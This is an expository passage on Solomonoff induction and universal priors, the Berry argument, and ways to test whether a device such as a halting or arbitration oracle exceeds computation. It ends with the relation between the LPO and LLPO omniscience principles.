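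| Forced guess | Call 0 or 1, winning a coin if right and losing one if wrong; debts are allowed | no limit |

Bounded betting is another form of the log-score game. A player who thinks the next bit is 1 with probability 0.7 can stake 40 per cent of their money on 1. This multiplies their money by 1.4 if the bit is 1 and by 0.6 if it is 0, which is twice the probability they gave to the actual bit. A player who starts with one coin and bets this way on every bit has 2^n × ν(x) coins after n bits, and dominance ensures that a player who bets with M's probabilities has at least w times as many.

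In the forced-guess game, some sequence makes the agent lose a coin every round. Each bit is the opposite of whichever bit M makes more probable given the bits before it, or, if there is a tie, the opposite of the agent's call. A player who always calls 0 does better on this sequence. Both players lose when the agent calls 0, because the bit is 1, but only the agent loses when it calls 1, because the bit is 0. Dai notes that the second case must keep happening, because after enough 1s in a row M will assign a higher probability to 1. The lead of the player who always calls 0 therefore grows without limit, even though that player does no reasoning.

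On the same sequence, M does nearly as well as a fair coin in the log-score game. It never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so it never gains on a predictor that always assigns 50 per cent. If that predictor has a weight of 2^(−10) in M, M's losses to it add up to at most 10 bits. M loses at least 0.32 bits whenever it gives the actual bit a probability of 0.4 or less, so this can happen at most 31 times. Its predictions must therefore approach 50 per cent, but when M is forced to guess, even a tiny preference for the wrong bit loses it a whole coin.

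The agent can avoid most of this loss by randomising its guesses. Suppose it guesses 0 or 1 with the probabilities that normalised M gives them. If M gives the actual bit probability p, the expected loss is 1 − 2p coins. This is never more than −ln(2p), which is M's log loss on that bit minus the fair coin's, in natural logarithms. These differences add up to at most 10 × ln 2, so the agent expects to lose less than 7 coins in total. This bound holds only if the sequence doesn't react to the agent's random choices.

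### Are hostile sequences exceptional?

Yudkowsky replied that the forced-guess example assumes an opponent strictly more intelligent than the agent. He argued that in "non-devilish environments" a guarantee of accurate beliefs should generally lead to good decisions. He preferred to prove first that an agent's beliefs are accurate and then derive results about its choices. This approach works well for data from a computable source. Dai himself quoted a paper in which Marcus Hutter aims to bound M's expected number of wrong guesses in terms of the errors made by a predictor that knows the source.

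Extending the defence to uncomputable data, however, requires hostile sequences to be rare among all possible sequences, including the uncomputable ones. Calling them rare requires a way to weight those sequences, and M can't supply one because it gives each uncomputable sequence probability zero. The fair-coin measure gives a perfectly hostile sequence probability zero, but it does the same to every other single sequence. An agent that already had a convincing prior over uncomputable worlds could use that prior instead of M.

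The defence is also weaker for any agent that someone could build. Only an uncomputable opponent can work out exactly what M favours. A real agent would use a computable approximation to M, so by Putnam's construction a computable opponent with a copy of the agent's program could work out what the agent favours and do the opposite. A competitor could plausibly be such an opponent, so a designer has good reason to let the agent randomise.

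### A sheet with a thousand digits of Ω

Suppose the aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box, showing what are supposedly the first thousand binary digits of Ω. Mathematicians check the first few digits quickly and a few more over the following generations, and all of them are correct. A person would become more confident in the sheet with each success. It might seem that M, by contrast, must still give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct, because the digits of Ω are algorithmically random.

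The argument leaves out the sheet. If the agent has seen the sheet, its input is a thousand digits followed by the results of the checks, and a short computable rule can produce those results by copying the sheet. We can build a comparison hypothesis from this rule.

1. For the thousand digits on the sheet, let the hypothesis give the same probabilities as M. After that, let it predict with certainty that each check will agree with the sheet.
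2. This hypothesis is approximable from below, because M is. It therefore has some positive weight w in M's mixture.
3. If x is the sheet and every check agrees, the hypothesis gives the whole input probability M(x). M gives the same input at least w × M(x).
4. So once the agent has seen the sheet, M gives a probability of at least w to agreement on all the checks, no matter how many there are.

If w is 2^(−30), M can assign the next agreement a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 197 times out of a thousand. The agent therefore becomes confident, though perhaps not within the few dozen digits that mathematicians could verify in practice. A person who began by giving the aliens a 1 per cent chance of being honest might become confident sooner because of this higher prior, though both can learn the rule.

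If the agent sees only the verified digits of Ω and never the sheet, M's total log score will stay within a constant of a fair coin's. The algorithmic randomness of Ω limits how far M can beat the coin, and dominance limits how far M can fall behind it. Over a thousand digits, M's log loss will be roughly a thousand bits. A person without the sheet will do no better, and comparing M with a person who has it would be unfair.

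These bounds don't prove that every prediction approaches 50 per cent, because M's small gains on some digits could keep offsetting its small losses on others. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik studied convergence on individual random sequences in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (2004) and *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007). *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) cites the 2007 paper for "a subtle exception" to the rule that the choice of universal machine usually makes no difference.

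A person can believe that the 900th digit on the sheet is correct even if nobody will ever check it. M still can't express this belief directly, because it assigns probabilities only to possible inputs, so whether an unchecked digit is correct makes no difference to it. Some of the programs in its mixture may well contain a theory of Ω and use the sheet to predict which programs will halt, but M adjusts their weights only according to how well they predict the input.

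### Rules that cover only some of the data

The comparison hypothesis worked because the whole sheet came first. Suppose instead the aliens read out one digit at a time and the mathematicians verify it before hearing the next. The input then consists of repeated pairs such as 00 11 00 11 11, where each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A hypothesis that uses M's predictions for the odd bits and the copying rule for the even ones would need M's predictions at every other step. Those predictions are not approximable from below, so the hypothesis may not be in the mixture.

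Lattimore and colleagues remark that any child would quickly learn this pattern. They prove that normalised M learns it too, along with every other computable rule that fixes some of the bits, however disorderly the other bits are. Plain M can fail to learn it. On some sequences of repeated pairs, the probability it gives the correct even bit stays above some positive constant but doesn't converge to 1, because too much of the remaining probability goes to programs that stop printing. This is a reason to normalise M, though normalisation makes no difference to most results about it.

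The proof that normalised M succeeds compares the weights of the wrong and the right bit.

1. Consider the programs that first break the rule at a given position. Because the rule is computable, a machine can detect the wrong bit and stop there. M's weight for the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a halting program prints exactly the string ending in that bit.
2. A halting program that prints this string can be turned into one that prints the same string with the last bit corrected, at the cost of another constant factor.
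3. For any infinite sequence, the probability that a halting program prints exactly the first n bits becomes negligible compared with M's probability for those bits as n grows. The wrong bit's share therefore shrinks to 0.

The third step relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of it. They give a different argument, which uses a game in which two players distribute probability over a tree of strings. The argument also shows how fast M learns. If a program of k bits decides which strings obey the rule, the squares of normalised M's errors on the bits the rule fixes add up to at most a constant times k^4 × 2^(2k). The errors themselves can add up without limit. For one computable rule, their sum is at least of the order of log N/(log log N)² on some strings of length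 N. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on likewise have an infinite sum, although the sum of their squares is finite.

The exponential bound improves if the agent only has to classify arbitrary strings, predicting for each a label that depends on that string alone. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of the squared errors is at most on the order of k³ × (log k)^4. Their example is a program that tells black-and-white films from colour ones. Such a program may be short even if no simple process generates the films.

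### Beliefs written in uncomputable notation

Dai objected that the log-score bound applies only to players who state their probabilities as numbers they can calculate. He imagined a person who believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where BB is the Busy Beaver function, and who can pay one coin for a bet that pays BB(101) coins if the bit is 0. The expected payment is BB(101)/BB(100), so a person who can prove that BB(101) is larger than BB(100) knows that the bet is favourable without calculating either number. The earlier choice between bets with chances Ω and ½(1 + Ω) could likewise be made without calculating Ω.

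M's bound still holds against a player with one such belief. The function BB is uncomputable, but BB(100) is a single whole number, and some program prints it by running the right 100-state machine and counting its steps. Perhaps nobody can identify that program, but a predictor with this probability built in has positive weight in M. The bound can fail only if the player follows an uncomputable rule for an infinite series of beliefs.

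The rule can be very simple. Suppose the data are the digits of Ω, and a player's stated probability of a 1 in round n is "the nth digit of Ω". Every prediction is correct, so the player's log score stays at 0 while M loses about one bit per round. But the player can't say what the next digit will be, and the referee needs a halting oracle to work out the score. In the forced-guess game, the player can't use the same belief to decide what to call. Uncomputable notation helps an agent choose only when the agent can prove something useful about the expression.

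Yudkowsky asked for a natural case in which this would matter, and Dai proposed a betting game. The data consist of BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. Betting on 0 pays one coin if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. Betting on 1 always pays 2^(−100) coins. After the first few runs, a person can prove that always betting on 1 is better than always betting on 0, because each run is so long that the tiny payments add up to far more than one coin before the next zero.

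An agent that uses M and maximises its expected payment in each round keeps making mistakes. After a run of BB(2^n) ones, it gives noticeable probabilities to simple guesses about the next run, for example that it will be exactly twice as long. When the next run reaches a guessed length, the agent gives a 0 a probability above 2^(−100) and bets on it. The real run is far longer than any such guess, so the agent forgoes a payment, and over infinitely many runs it falls behind without limit. The log-score bound still holds because small errors in a very small probability barely affect the log score, even though the bet depends on them. Each mistake costs only 2^(−100) of a coin, and the runs soon become extremely long, so the example matters more for the theory than for any agent with a finite lifetime.

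Demski suggested treating such beliefs as incompletely specified probability distributions, since the agent's logic can prove only some facts about them. Dai accepted that an agent will also face pairs of actions for which it can't prove that either has the higher expected value. He said choosing between them would take a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he didn't have. For the same reason, he wanted to go beyond the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai thought a machine should also look for changes that are only likely to be improvements.

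### Priors over wider classes of hypotheses

If M leaves out the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle, the simplest way to include it is to give the universal machine a halting oracle and define the prior as before. The infinite list of correct halting answers then has positive probability, because a short program on the new machine prints it. Dai rejected this in 2005 because the new prior gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, and the same problem recurs at every higher level.

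A second problem also recurs at each level. According to Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, machines with any fixed, deterministic oracle cannot compute the predictions of the best predictor of this type for those machines. A stronger oracle can compute them, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and machines with the stronger oracle cannot compute the best predictor for that larger class. Sterkenburg draws the same conclusion for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Kusum avoids the regress with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may consult the same oracle and can randomise its answer where none is forced.

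Demski mentioned another candidate, Schmidhuber's universal distribution over "descriptions", but noted that it isn't even limit computable. An agent could approximate part of it by using a theorem prover to show that as many descriptions as possible converge. He wondered whether that differs significantly from approximating M, and later conceded that a computable approximation can't strictly dominate M. He still hoped to gain a prior with additional good properties, such as the ability to recognise a halting oracle explicitly given enough evidence for one.

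Dai's own proposal avoids the hierarchy of machines. It uses a formal set theory and treats an object as simpler the fewer symbols the theory's language needs to describe it. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. As with Ω's programs, the weights have a finite sum only if no description is the beginning of another. Halting oracles, and oracles for machines with halting oracles, have short descriptions in set theory, so they all get positive weight.

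Some descriptions have a meaning that nobody can work out. In the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later list of the difficulties, someone asked what to do with "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The usual axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. One answer was that the weight goes to 0 if the hypothesis is true and to 1 if it is false, although the agent doesn't know which. Agents already have to act without knowing the answers to other open mathematical questions, and a general method for doing so might work here too.

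Dai found a gap in his proposal that remains even if every description has a definite meaning. The prior gives probability zero to a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true, but people would consider such a device very unlikely, not impossible. The probability is zero because the device has no finite description in the language of set theory. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no formula in that language defines truth for the language. If one did, it could be used to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

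A critic in the later discussion argued that zero is the right probability, because a device that answers every question about the universe would also have to answer questions about itself, which leads to a contradiction. The response was that the device only has to answer questions about set theory, and that describing the universe that contains it would require a richer language, in which the description is consistent.

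### The Berry argument

The Berry paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in fewer than twelve words", which seems to define that integer in fewer than twelve words. In 2009 Dai used the same idea against every attempt at a truly universal prior. Let P be any prior over a list of objects, and let ε be a tiny number with a short name. Dai used 1/3↑↑↑3, whose denominator is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Let x be the first object on the list whose probability under P is below ε. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a reasonable probability. P gives it almost none, so P isn't universal.

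Demski first questioned whether an object's probability should depend only on the length of its description. He then asked whether the argument still works if a universal prior only has to dominate other priors. Dai replied with a second version of the argument, which constructs a prior P′ that P doesn't dominate.

1. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find the first object to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑n. One always exists, because infinitely many objects share a total probability of 1.
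2. Let P′ give that object 1/3^n. (If the same object comes up for several values of n, use the smallest.) These probabilities add up to at most 1/2.
3. Let P′ give every other object c times its probability under P, with c chosen so that the total is 1.

For n = 2, P gives the object a probability of less than 1 in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it at least 1/9. For n = 3, P gives the object less than Dai's ε, while P′ gives it at least 1/27. The ratio of P′ to P has no upper limit, so no positive constant w makes P at least w times P′ everywhere.

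P′ is definable whenever P is. Dai placed it at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy, a series of languages in which each can define truth for the one below. So a prior that dominates everything definable in some language can't be definable in that language. M avoids a contradiction at its own level because its class of hypotheses is not closed under this construction. The construction has to find the first object with a probability below ε, which requires confirming an upper bound, and an agent that approximates M from below can't do that in general.

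Demski's main reply was that x might be ill-defined, because a truly universal prior would refer to every level of the hierarchy and so could not belong to any of them. Dai answered that x is well defined whenever P is. He added that if the problem arises only when we talk about all well-defined priors at once, anyone can still refute each particular candidate. Demski agreed, and said that on such a view a universal prior would fail to be well defined by its own standards, just as the language's theory of truth does. He was dissatisfied with the existing solutions to the paradoxes of truth, but expected that a real solution would also work for priors. Alternatively, a solution might leave Dai's argument intact and explain why that is acceptable.

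One explanation is that x doesn't deserve a higher probability. A commenter on the later list objected that the phrase describing x can't be used to compute it, so it isn't a description in Solomonoff's sense. The reply was that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. As with the black box, if such devices are possible, M is too narrow, and so is any other prior one can write down.

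Dai also suggested a natural stopping point, a language that contains every truth a computable mind could prove, since a computable agent would have no use for any others. Demski pointed out that this language would contain every truth that can be stated in finitely many words, because for each one there is a computable logic that asserts it. He said that one can always improve a computable logic by adding true axioms, but it is hard to know which ones are true. M's mixture similarly contains, for any n, a predictor with the first n digits of Ω built in, alongside a predictor for every other string of n digits.

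## Testing a claim that a device exceeds computation

An agent that uses a universal prior can learn to rely on a black box that answers halting questions, but a record of correct answers doesn't prove that the box will always be right. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors will one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, repeat his question and conclude that no finite test could show such a device to be genuine, because it would have to answer infinitely many questions correctly. They expect a false claim to be easier to refute, since one wrong answer is enough.

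Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable. A law of the form "every number n has property p" meets this standard if we can check p for each n, because one exception refutes it. Jessica Taylor asked whether the claim that a device exceeds computation can also meet it. Here, a claim about a device is refutable if, whenever the claim is false, a finite calculation using finitely many of the device's answers can prove it false.

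### Halting oracles that must give a time

If a supposed halting oracle wrongly says that a program never halts, a tester can expose the error by running the program until it halts. Running the program cannot expose a wrong answer of "halts", because a program that has not halted yet might still halt later. A proof that the program runs forever would expose the error, but no sound theory can prove this for every program that runs forever. A false claim that a box is a halting oracle therefore cannot always be refuted.

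For each program, Taylor's constructive halting oracle returns either "never halts" or a whole number n, meaning that the program halts within n steps. This definition follows the constructive reading of "either there is a step at which the program halts or there isn't". The tester can expose a wrong "never halts" as before, and a wrong n by running the program for n steps. Supplying n takes no more power than an ordinary halting oracle has, since anyone with an ordinary oracle can find n by running each program that the oracle identifies as halting.

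### A game of witnesses

Taylor extended the argument to questions that even a halting oracle can't always answer, such as whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers. A box must support its answer with an object called a witness. For "yes", the witness is a rule that takes any number x and returns a perfect number above x. For "no", it is a number above which there are no perfect numbers.

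If the box wrongly answers "no", some perfect number is larger than its x, and a search will find it. If it wrongly answers "yes", there is a largest perfect number. The tester doesn't know which number that is, but can enter 1, 2, 3 and so on into the box's rule. When the tester enters the largest perfect number, the rule will return something that isn't a larger one. The same two searches also expose a box that gives the right answer with a faulty witness.

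Harder questions have longer chains of "there is" and "for every", such as "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂, f holds", where a program can check f for any given numbers. The box chooses whether to defend or attack the statement, and the tester takes the other side. If the box defends, it picks the x's and the tester picks the y's, in order, and each choice may depend only on earlier ones. They then calculate f, and the defender wins if it holds. If the statement is false, then whatever x₁ the box picks, some y₁ makes the rest of the statement false, and the same is true at every later turn. The tester can therefore beat any box that takes the wrong side, and can find a winning line of play by trying every finite one. A commenter recognised this as game semantics, in which a sentence is true exactly when its defender has a winning strategy.

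Leitsch and colleagues describe a related game with chance moves, in which a tester can check an answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a box reports that no relabeling of one network's points would make it identical to another. In each round, the tester secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles its labels, and the box must identify which network was picked. If the networks were the same up to relabeling, the box could do no better than chance, and would pass N rounds with probability 2^(−N).

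### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of AI alignment, objected that a real agent observes only finitely many bits at a time. A box therefore has to print an arbitrary whole number digit by digit, and the tester doesn't know in advance how many digits there will be.

Suppose the box's answers follow a nonstandard model of PA in which some programs that run forever "halt" at a step larger than every ordinary number. The box may answer "halts" when asked about a program that searches for a contradiction in PA, and then print digits without end. The tester can't distinguish this box from a genuine one that is printing a very long number, at least without assuming axioms beyond PA.

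A deadline doesn't solve the problem. The longest halting time of an n-bit program grows faster than any computable function of n, and so does the number of digits needed to write it down, so any computable deadline would reject some correct answers. Leitsch and colleagues prove a similar result about proofs. If a computable function bounded the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement, a program could decide which statements are provable by checking all proofs up to that length. No such bound can therefore exist for an undecidable problem. Leitsch and colleagues suggest a more modest test, in which people pose problems they have already solved. If the box answers all of them correctly, and its speed doesn't depend on how complex the proofs are, it at least behaves differently from a computable proof system.

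Taylor replied that the point was important and that she had missed it. She added a note restricting her result to boxes that we can assume return an ordinary whole number.

Kosoy also described the objection as a special case of a general theorem that an environment must be computable if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis about it. The proof is short for tests that detect every wrong box after finitely many bits. Suppose a claim fixes every bit that a box will print, and the correct first bit is 1.

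1. Run the test on all strings that begin with 0, taking longer and longer strings.
2. At some length the test will have rejected them all. Otherwise there would be arbitrarily long strings beginning with 0 that it never rejects, and therefore an infinite sequence beginning with 0 that it never rejects. (This step is Kőnig's lemma.) But that sequence is wrong, so the test must reject it.
3. The test never rejects the correct sequence, so this search identifies the first bit. The same method finds every later bit, which makes the whole sequence computable.

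The argument doesn't apply to a box that returns whole numbers all at once, because each step has infinitely many possible answers and no search can eliminate them all.

Suppose a sealed box supposedly prints the digits of Ω. Because the claim fixes every bit and Ω is uncomputable, some wrong boxes can't be refuted, namely those whose number is too large. In the toy machine from earlier, let program 111 search for a contradiction in PA, so that the halting probability is really 0.625. If the box prints 0.01, its number is at most 0.5, and the tester can reject it at step 50, when the running total reaches 0.625. If the box prints 0.11, its number is at least 0.75, and running the machine longer will never refute it.

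Weaker kinds of test can identify a halting oracle exactly. Suppose a box labels each program "halts" or "never halts". A tester runs the programs labelled "halts" and rings a bell each time the next one on the list halts. It also runs the programs labelled "never halts", and stops ringing for good if one of them halts. A wrong "halts" label also stops the bell, because the tester waits forever for that program. The bell therefore rings infinitely often exactly when the box is a halting oracle, but no finite number of rings can prove that it is one. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The computable testability of theories making uncomputable predictions*, compare many such standards of success. For each one, they work out how uncomputable a theory's predictions can be if a computable method is to meet it. As one consequence, they report a computable method whose reliability even highly idealised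 Bayesian agents can't match.

### Arbitration oracles

In a second post, Taylor considered only boxes that return a single bit. Given a yes/no program, the arbitration oracle from the earlier argument about cuts must return the program's output if it halts, and may return either 0 or 1 if it never halts.

The tester can now expose any wrong answer by running the program, because an answer can be wrong only if the program halts and returns the other bit. The claim specifies only some of the box's answers, so Kosoy's theorem about complete hypotheses doesn't apply.

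| Box | Wrong answers that may escape exposure |
|---|---|
| Halting oracle | "halts", for a program that runs forever |
| Constructive halting oracle, whole number given at once | none |
| Constructive halting oracle, digits given one at a time | an endless number, for a program that runs forever |
| Arbitration oracle | none |

No program can be an arbitration oracle. If a program O were one, we could write a program N that runs O on N's own text and outputs 1 − O(N). N would always halt, so O would have to match its output. That would make O(N) equal to 1 − O(N), which is impossible for a bit.

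The proof requires N to contain a program for O, so it doesn't rule out an uncomputable box. If such a box existed, the claim that it is an arbitration oracle would be refutable and would imply that the box exceeds computation.

Scott Aaronson had earlier posed the same task as the "consistent guessing problem". His *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011) uses it to prove Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's theorem. Rosser's theorem states that no program can list the axioms of a theory that is consistent, complete (it proves or disproves every statement) and strong enough to describe computations. If one could, a program could answer any arbitration question by searching for a proof or disproof of "M returns 1". The search always ends because the theory is complete. If M halts, the theory can prove what M returns, so a consistent theory won't prove the opposite. If M never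 halts, either answer is acceptable. The argument works even if the theory proves some false statements, as long as it is consistent. Aaronson later added that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument.

### The limit of what a PA reasoner can refute

Aaronson's argument turns a complete, consistent theory into an arbitration oracle. Taylor used the reverse construction, which extends PA to a complete, consistent theory with the help of an arbitration oracle.

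1. Put all statements of arithmetic in a list and take the first one, s.
2. Write a program that searches through all proofs from PA and the commitments made so far. It returns 1 if it finds a proof of s, and 0 if it finds a proof of "not s".
3. Ask the oracle about this program. If the answer is 1, commit to s, and if it is 0, commit to "not s". Then move on to the next statement.

If PA is consistent, the commitments never contradict it or each other. Suppose the commitments made before s are consistent with PA, and that adding s would produce a contradiction. Then the axioms and earlier commitments already prove "not s", and they don't prove s. The program in step 2 therefore returns 0, the oracle must answer 0, and the procedure adds "not s". The same reasoning applies if adding "not s" would produce a contradiction.

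For example, let s be "program 111 halts", where 111 again searches for a contradiction in PA. PA can't settle this, so the oracle may answer 1, and the procedure then accepts a false sentence. When it later reaches "111 halts within a thousand steps", PA proves this false, so the oracle has to answer 0. The result is a complete description of a nonstandard model in which the toy machine's halting probability is 0.75.

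A box with access to an arbitration oracle can imitate much stronger devices. Let P be any property that we can define in arithmetic with an added symbol for the box's answers, such as "it is a halting oracle". If PA plus the axiom that the box has property P is consistent, the box can use the arbitration oracle to complete this theory and answer every question according to the completion. Its answers never contradict the theory, so a tester who reasons in PA can't refute the claim that the box has property P.

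If P is refutable in PA, the imitation must have P, because otherwise the tester could expose it. Some box with property P therefore needs only an arbitration oracle, so no refutable claim can guarantee more power than that. The tester can still check Kosoy's example of an incomplete but testable hypothesis, that a box is "a halting oracle in some model of PA".

### Stronger theories, simplicity and a second oracle

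One commenter doubted that consistency with PA was the right standard, since a tester might have good reasons to adopt a stronger theory. A stronger theory does rule out some imitations. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so a tester who accepts ZFC can reject a box that reports that program 111 halts. But an arbitration oracle can complete ZFC just as it completes PA, and the resulting imitation will pass this tester's check too. The same construction works for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, so no such theory lets a tester rule out every imitation.

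The commenter also asked whether a weaker theory, without PA's induction axioms, would be enough. A tester can expose a wrong answer from an arbitration oracle by checking a finite calculation, which doesn't need induction.

The objection from simplicity is harder to dismiss. "This box is a halting oracle" is a short hypothesis that fits the data, so perhaps we should accept it even if we couldn't refute it. Chow (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, argued that when no possible experiment separates two physical theories, any reason for choosing between them is "less compelling than direct experimental refutation". According to a reply to Taylor's commenter, a version of Solomonoff induction that allows for such oracles probably gives the genuine halting oracle more weight than the imitation, but only by a constant factor. As long as both hypotheses predict the same answers, further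 testing doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If the constant is large, an agent might reasonably act as if the box were genuine, but its confidence would come from the prior.

A tester might also have an arbitration oracle. Taylor argued that this wouldn't raise this limit either, because a single hidden arbitration oracle could control both the tester's device and the box under test and keep their answers consistent. A commenter asked what would happen if the tester's oracle were independent of the one behind the imitation, and suspected that it would make no difference. Taylor thought it unlikely that two arbitration oracles would help more than one, but didn't know how to prove it.

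An independent oracle can expose some imitations. Let M search for a contradiction in PA and return 1 if it finds one. Suppose the imitation reports that M halts, but the tester's oracle answers 0 for M. If M halted, it would return 1, and a correct arbitration oracle would have to answer 1. A tester who trusts the oracle can therefore conclude that the imitation is wrong. For every false report that a machine halts, there is some arbitration oracle that exposes it in this way. But the tester's oracle could also have answered 1, and then there would be no conflict. Taylor's conclusion holds for tests that are guaranteed to work with any correct arbitration oracle, because one of those oracles may agree with the imitation.

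### Why arbitration is easier than halting

The ceiling would mean little if an arbitration oracle were as powerful as a halting oracle. We can use a halting oracle to build an arbitration oracle. We check whether a program halts, then run it to get its output if it does, or answer 0 if it doesn't. In the comments on his post, Aaronson asked whether the reverse is possible. The computer scientist Andrew Drucker posted a proof that it isn't, found a gap in it, and then gave a corrected argument.

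The question is what an arbitration oracle can do regardless of which free answers it gives. Some arbitration oracles can be very strong. One that answers 0 for every program that runs forever is as good as a halting oracle, because we can find out whether P halts by asking about a program that runs P and returns 1 when P stops. Another might encode a list of uncomputable facts in its free answers. A general method for solving the halting problem with any arbitration oracle couldn't rely on such answers.

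Taylor published her own proof in 2024. It considers machines that can consult an oracle while they run.

1. A halting oracle can't determine, for every machine that consults a halting oracle, whether that machine halts. The proof is the same as Turing's, with the oracle added.
2. Now take a machine M that consults an arbitration oracle, and ask whether M halts no matter which arbitration oracle it consults. Taylor turns this into a question about proofs. She writes down a theory with one symbol for each answer the oracle might give, one for each state M might reach, and a symbol H for "M halts". The axioms give the correct answer for every yes/no program that halts, and state how M moves from each state to the next.
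3. If M halts with every arbitration oracle, H is true in every model of the theory, so the theory proves H. If M runs forever with some arbitration oracle, that run provides a model in which H is false, so the theory doesn't prove H. A search for a proof of H therefore halts exactly when M halts with all of them, and an ordinary halting oracle can tell whether the search halts.
4. Suppose that some method could extract halting answers from any arbitration oracle. We could then convert every machine that consults a halting oracle into one that consults an arbitration oracle and halts in the same cases. By step 3, a halting oracle could determine whether the converted machine halts, which contradicts step 1.

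The result also follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. According to the theorem, any infinite binary tree that a program can compute has a path that is "low", meaning that an ordinary halting oracle can solve the halting problem for machines that consult that path. The arbitration oracles are exactly the infinite paths through one such tree. Each branch of this tree records possible answers about the first program, the second, and so on, and ends as soon as running the programs shows that one of its answers is wrong. Some arbitration oracle is therefore low, and a low oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a halting oracle could solve the halting problem for machines that consult a halting oracle, which is impossible.

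Drucker's corrected argument, in the comments on *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, leads to the stronger conclusion that for any uncomputable set, some arbitration oracle is of no use for computing it. The same is true of numbers, so no method can compute Ω, or any other particular uncomputable number, from every arbitration oracle. An agent with an arbitration oracle could still do things no program can, such as always choosing correctly between the two investments described earlier, where either choice is acceptable in a tie.

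### The lesser limited principle of omniscience

Constructive mathematicians had already separated these two abilities. The halting problem corresponds to the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), and arbitration corresponds to a weaker principle, the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO):

If a sequence of 0s and 1s contains at most one 1, then either all its even-numbered terms are 0 or all its odd-numbered terms are 0.

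An arbitration question about a yes/no program M can be turned into this form by running M and writing two terms of the sequence for each step. If M returns 1 at some step, that step's even-numbered term is 1. If M returns 0, the step's odd-numbered term is 1. All other terms are 0. An agent that learns that the odd-numbered terms are all 0 knows that M never returns 0, so it can safely answer 1. If M never halts, every term is 0 and either answer is correct.

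*Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (Brattka and Gherardi, 2009) compares LPO roughly to the law of excluded middle, and LLPO to the rule that if A and B are not both true, then A is false or B is false. Here A is "M returns 1" and B is "M returns 0". The paper also describes LLPO as a translation from three-valued logic (true, false and unknown) into ordinary two-valued logic. *Dividing by zero* (2016) notes that LLPO is equivalent to choosing one of two options when some process may eventually rule out one of them.

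These comparisons use Weihrauch reducibility. One problem reduces to another if one computable procedure turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second, and another turns any correct answer to the second into a correct answer to the first. LLPO reduces to LPO because LPO can determine whether there is a 1 among the even-numbered terms. If there is, the odd-numbered terms are a correct choice, and if not, the even-numbered terms are. Brattka and Gherardi prove that LPO doesn't reduce to LLPO. Even the answers to infinitely many LLPO questions, given all at once, are not enough to answer a single LPO question.

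An infinite batch of LPO answers lets an agent compute exactly the limit computable functions, and so obtain Ω. An infinite batch of LLPO answers is equivalent to weak Kőnig's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. If a problem reduces to such a batch and has only one correct answer for each input, an ordinary program can solve it. LLPO therefore helps only when several answers are acceptable, which agrees with Kosoy's theorem about complete hypotheses.

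Another result seems to conflict with this. According to *Banach's theorem in higher order reverse mathematics* (2023), if a single function solves LLPO for every sequence, then some function solves LPO, because a function always gives the same answer to the same sequence. Consider a function that chooses the even-numbered terms for the sequence of all 0s. Given any sequence, we build a new one by writing 0s until the first 1 appears in the original, then putting a 1 in the next even-numbered place and writing 0s from then on. If a 1 ever appears in the original, the function has to choose the odd-numbered terms of the new sequence. If none does, the new sequence is all 0s and the function chooses the even-numbered terms. Its choice therefore answers the LPO question for the original sequence.

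The trick requires knowing which half the function chooses for the sequence of all 0s. A Weihrauch reduction has to work without knowing this, and in a batch of questions the choice may vary with the other questions. The trick fails on arbitration oracles for a similar reason. They receive programs instead of sequences, so an oracle may answer 1 for one program that runs forever and 0 for another, even though both produce the same sequence of 0s.

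### A logic that stops at arbitration

One commenter found it an interesting coincidence that arbitration is the strongest ability we can test in this way and apparently also the strongest that can consistently apply to itself, provided the oracle may randomise. Taylor suggested that if no one can refute claims about stronger devices, there could perhaps be a logic in which people can reason about computation up to arbitration oracles but can't define anything beyond them. PA is not such a logic, since it can define a halting oracle and every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

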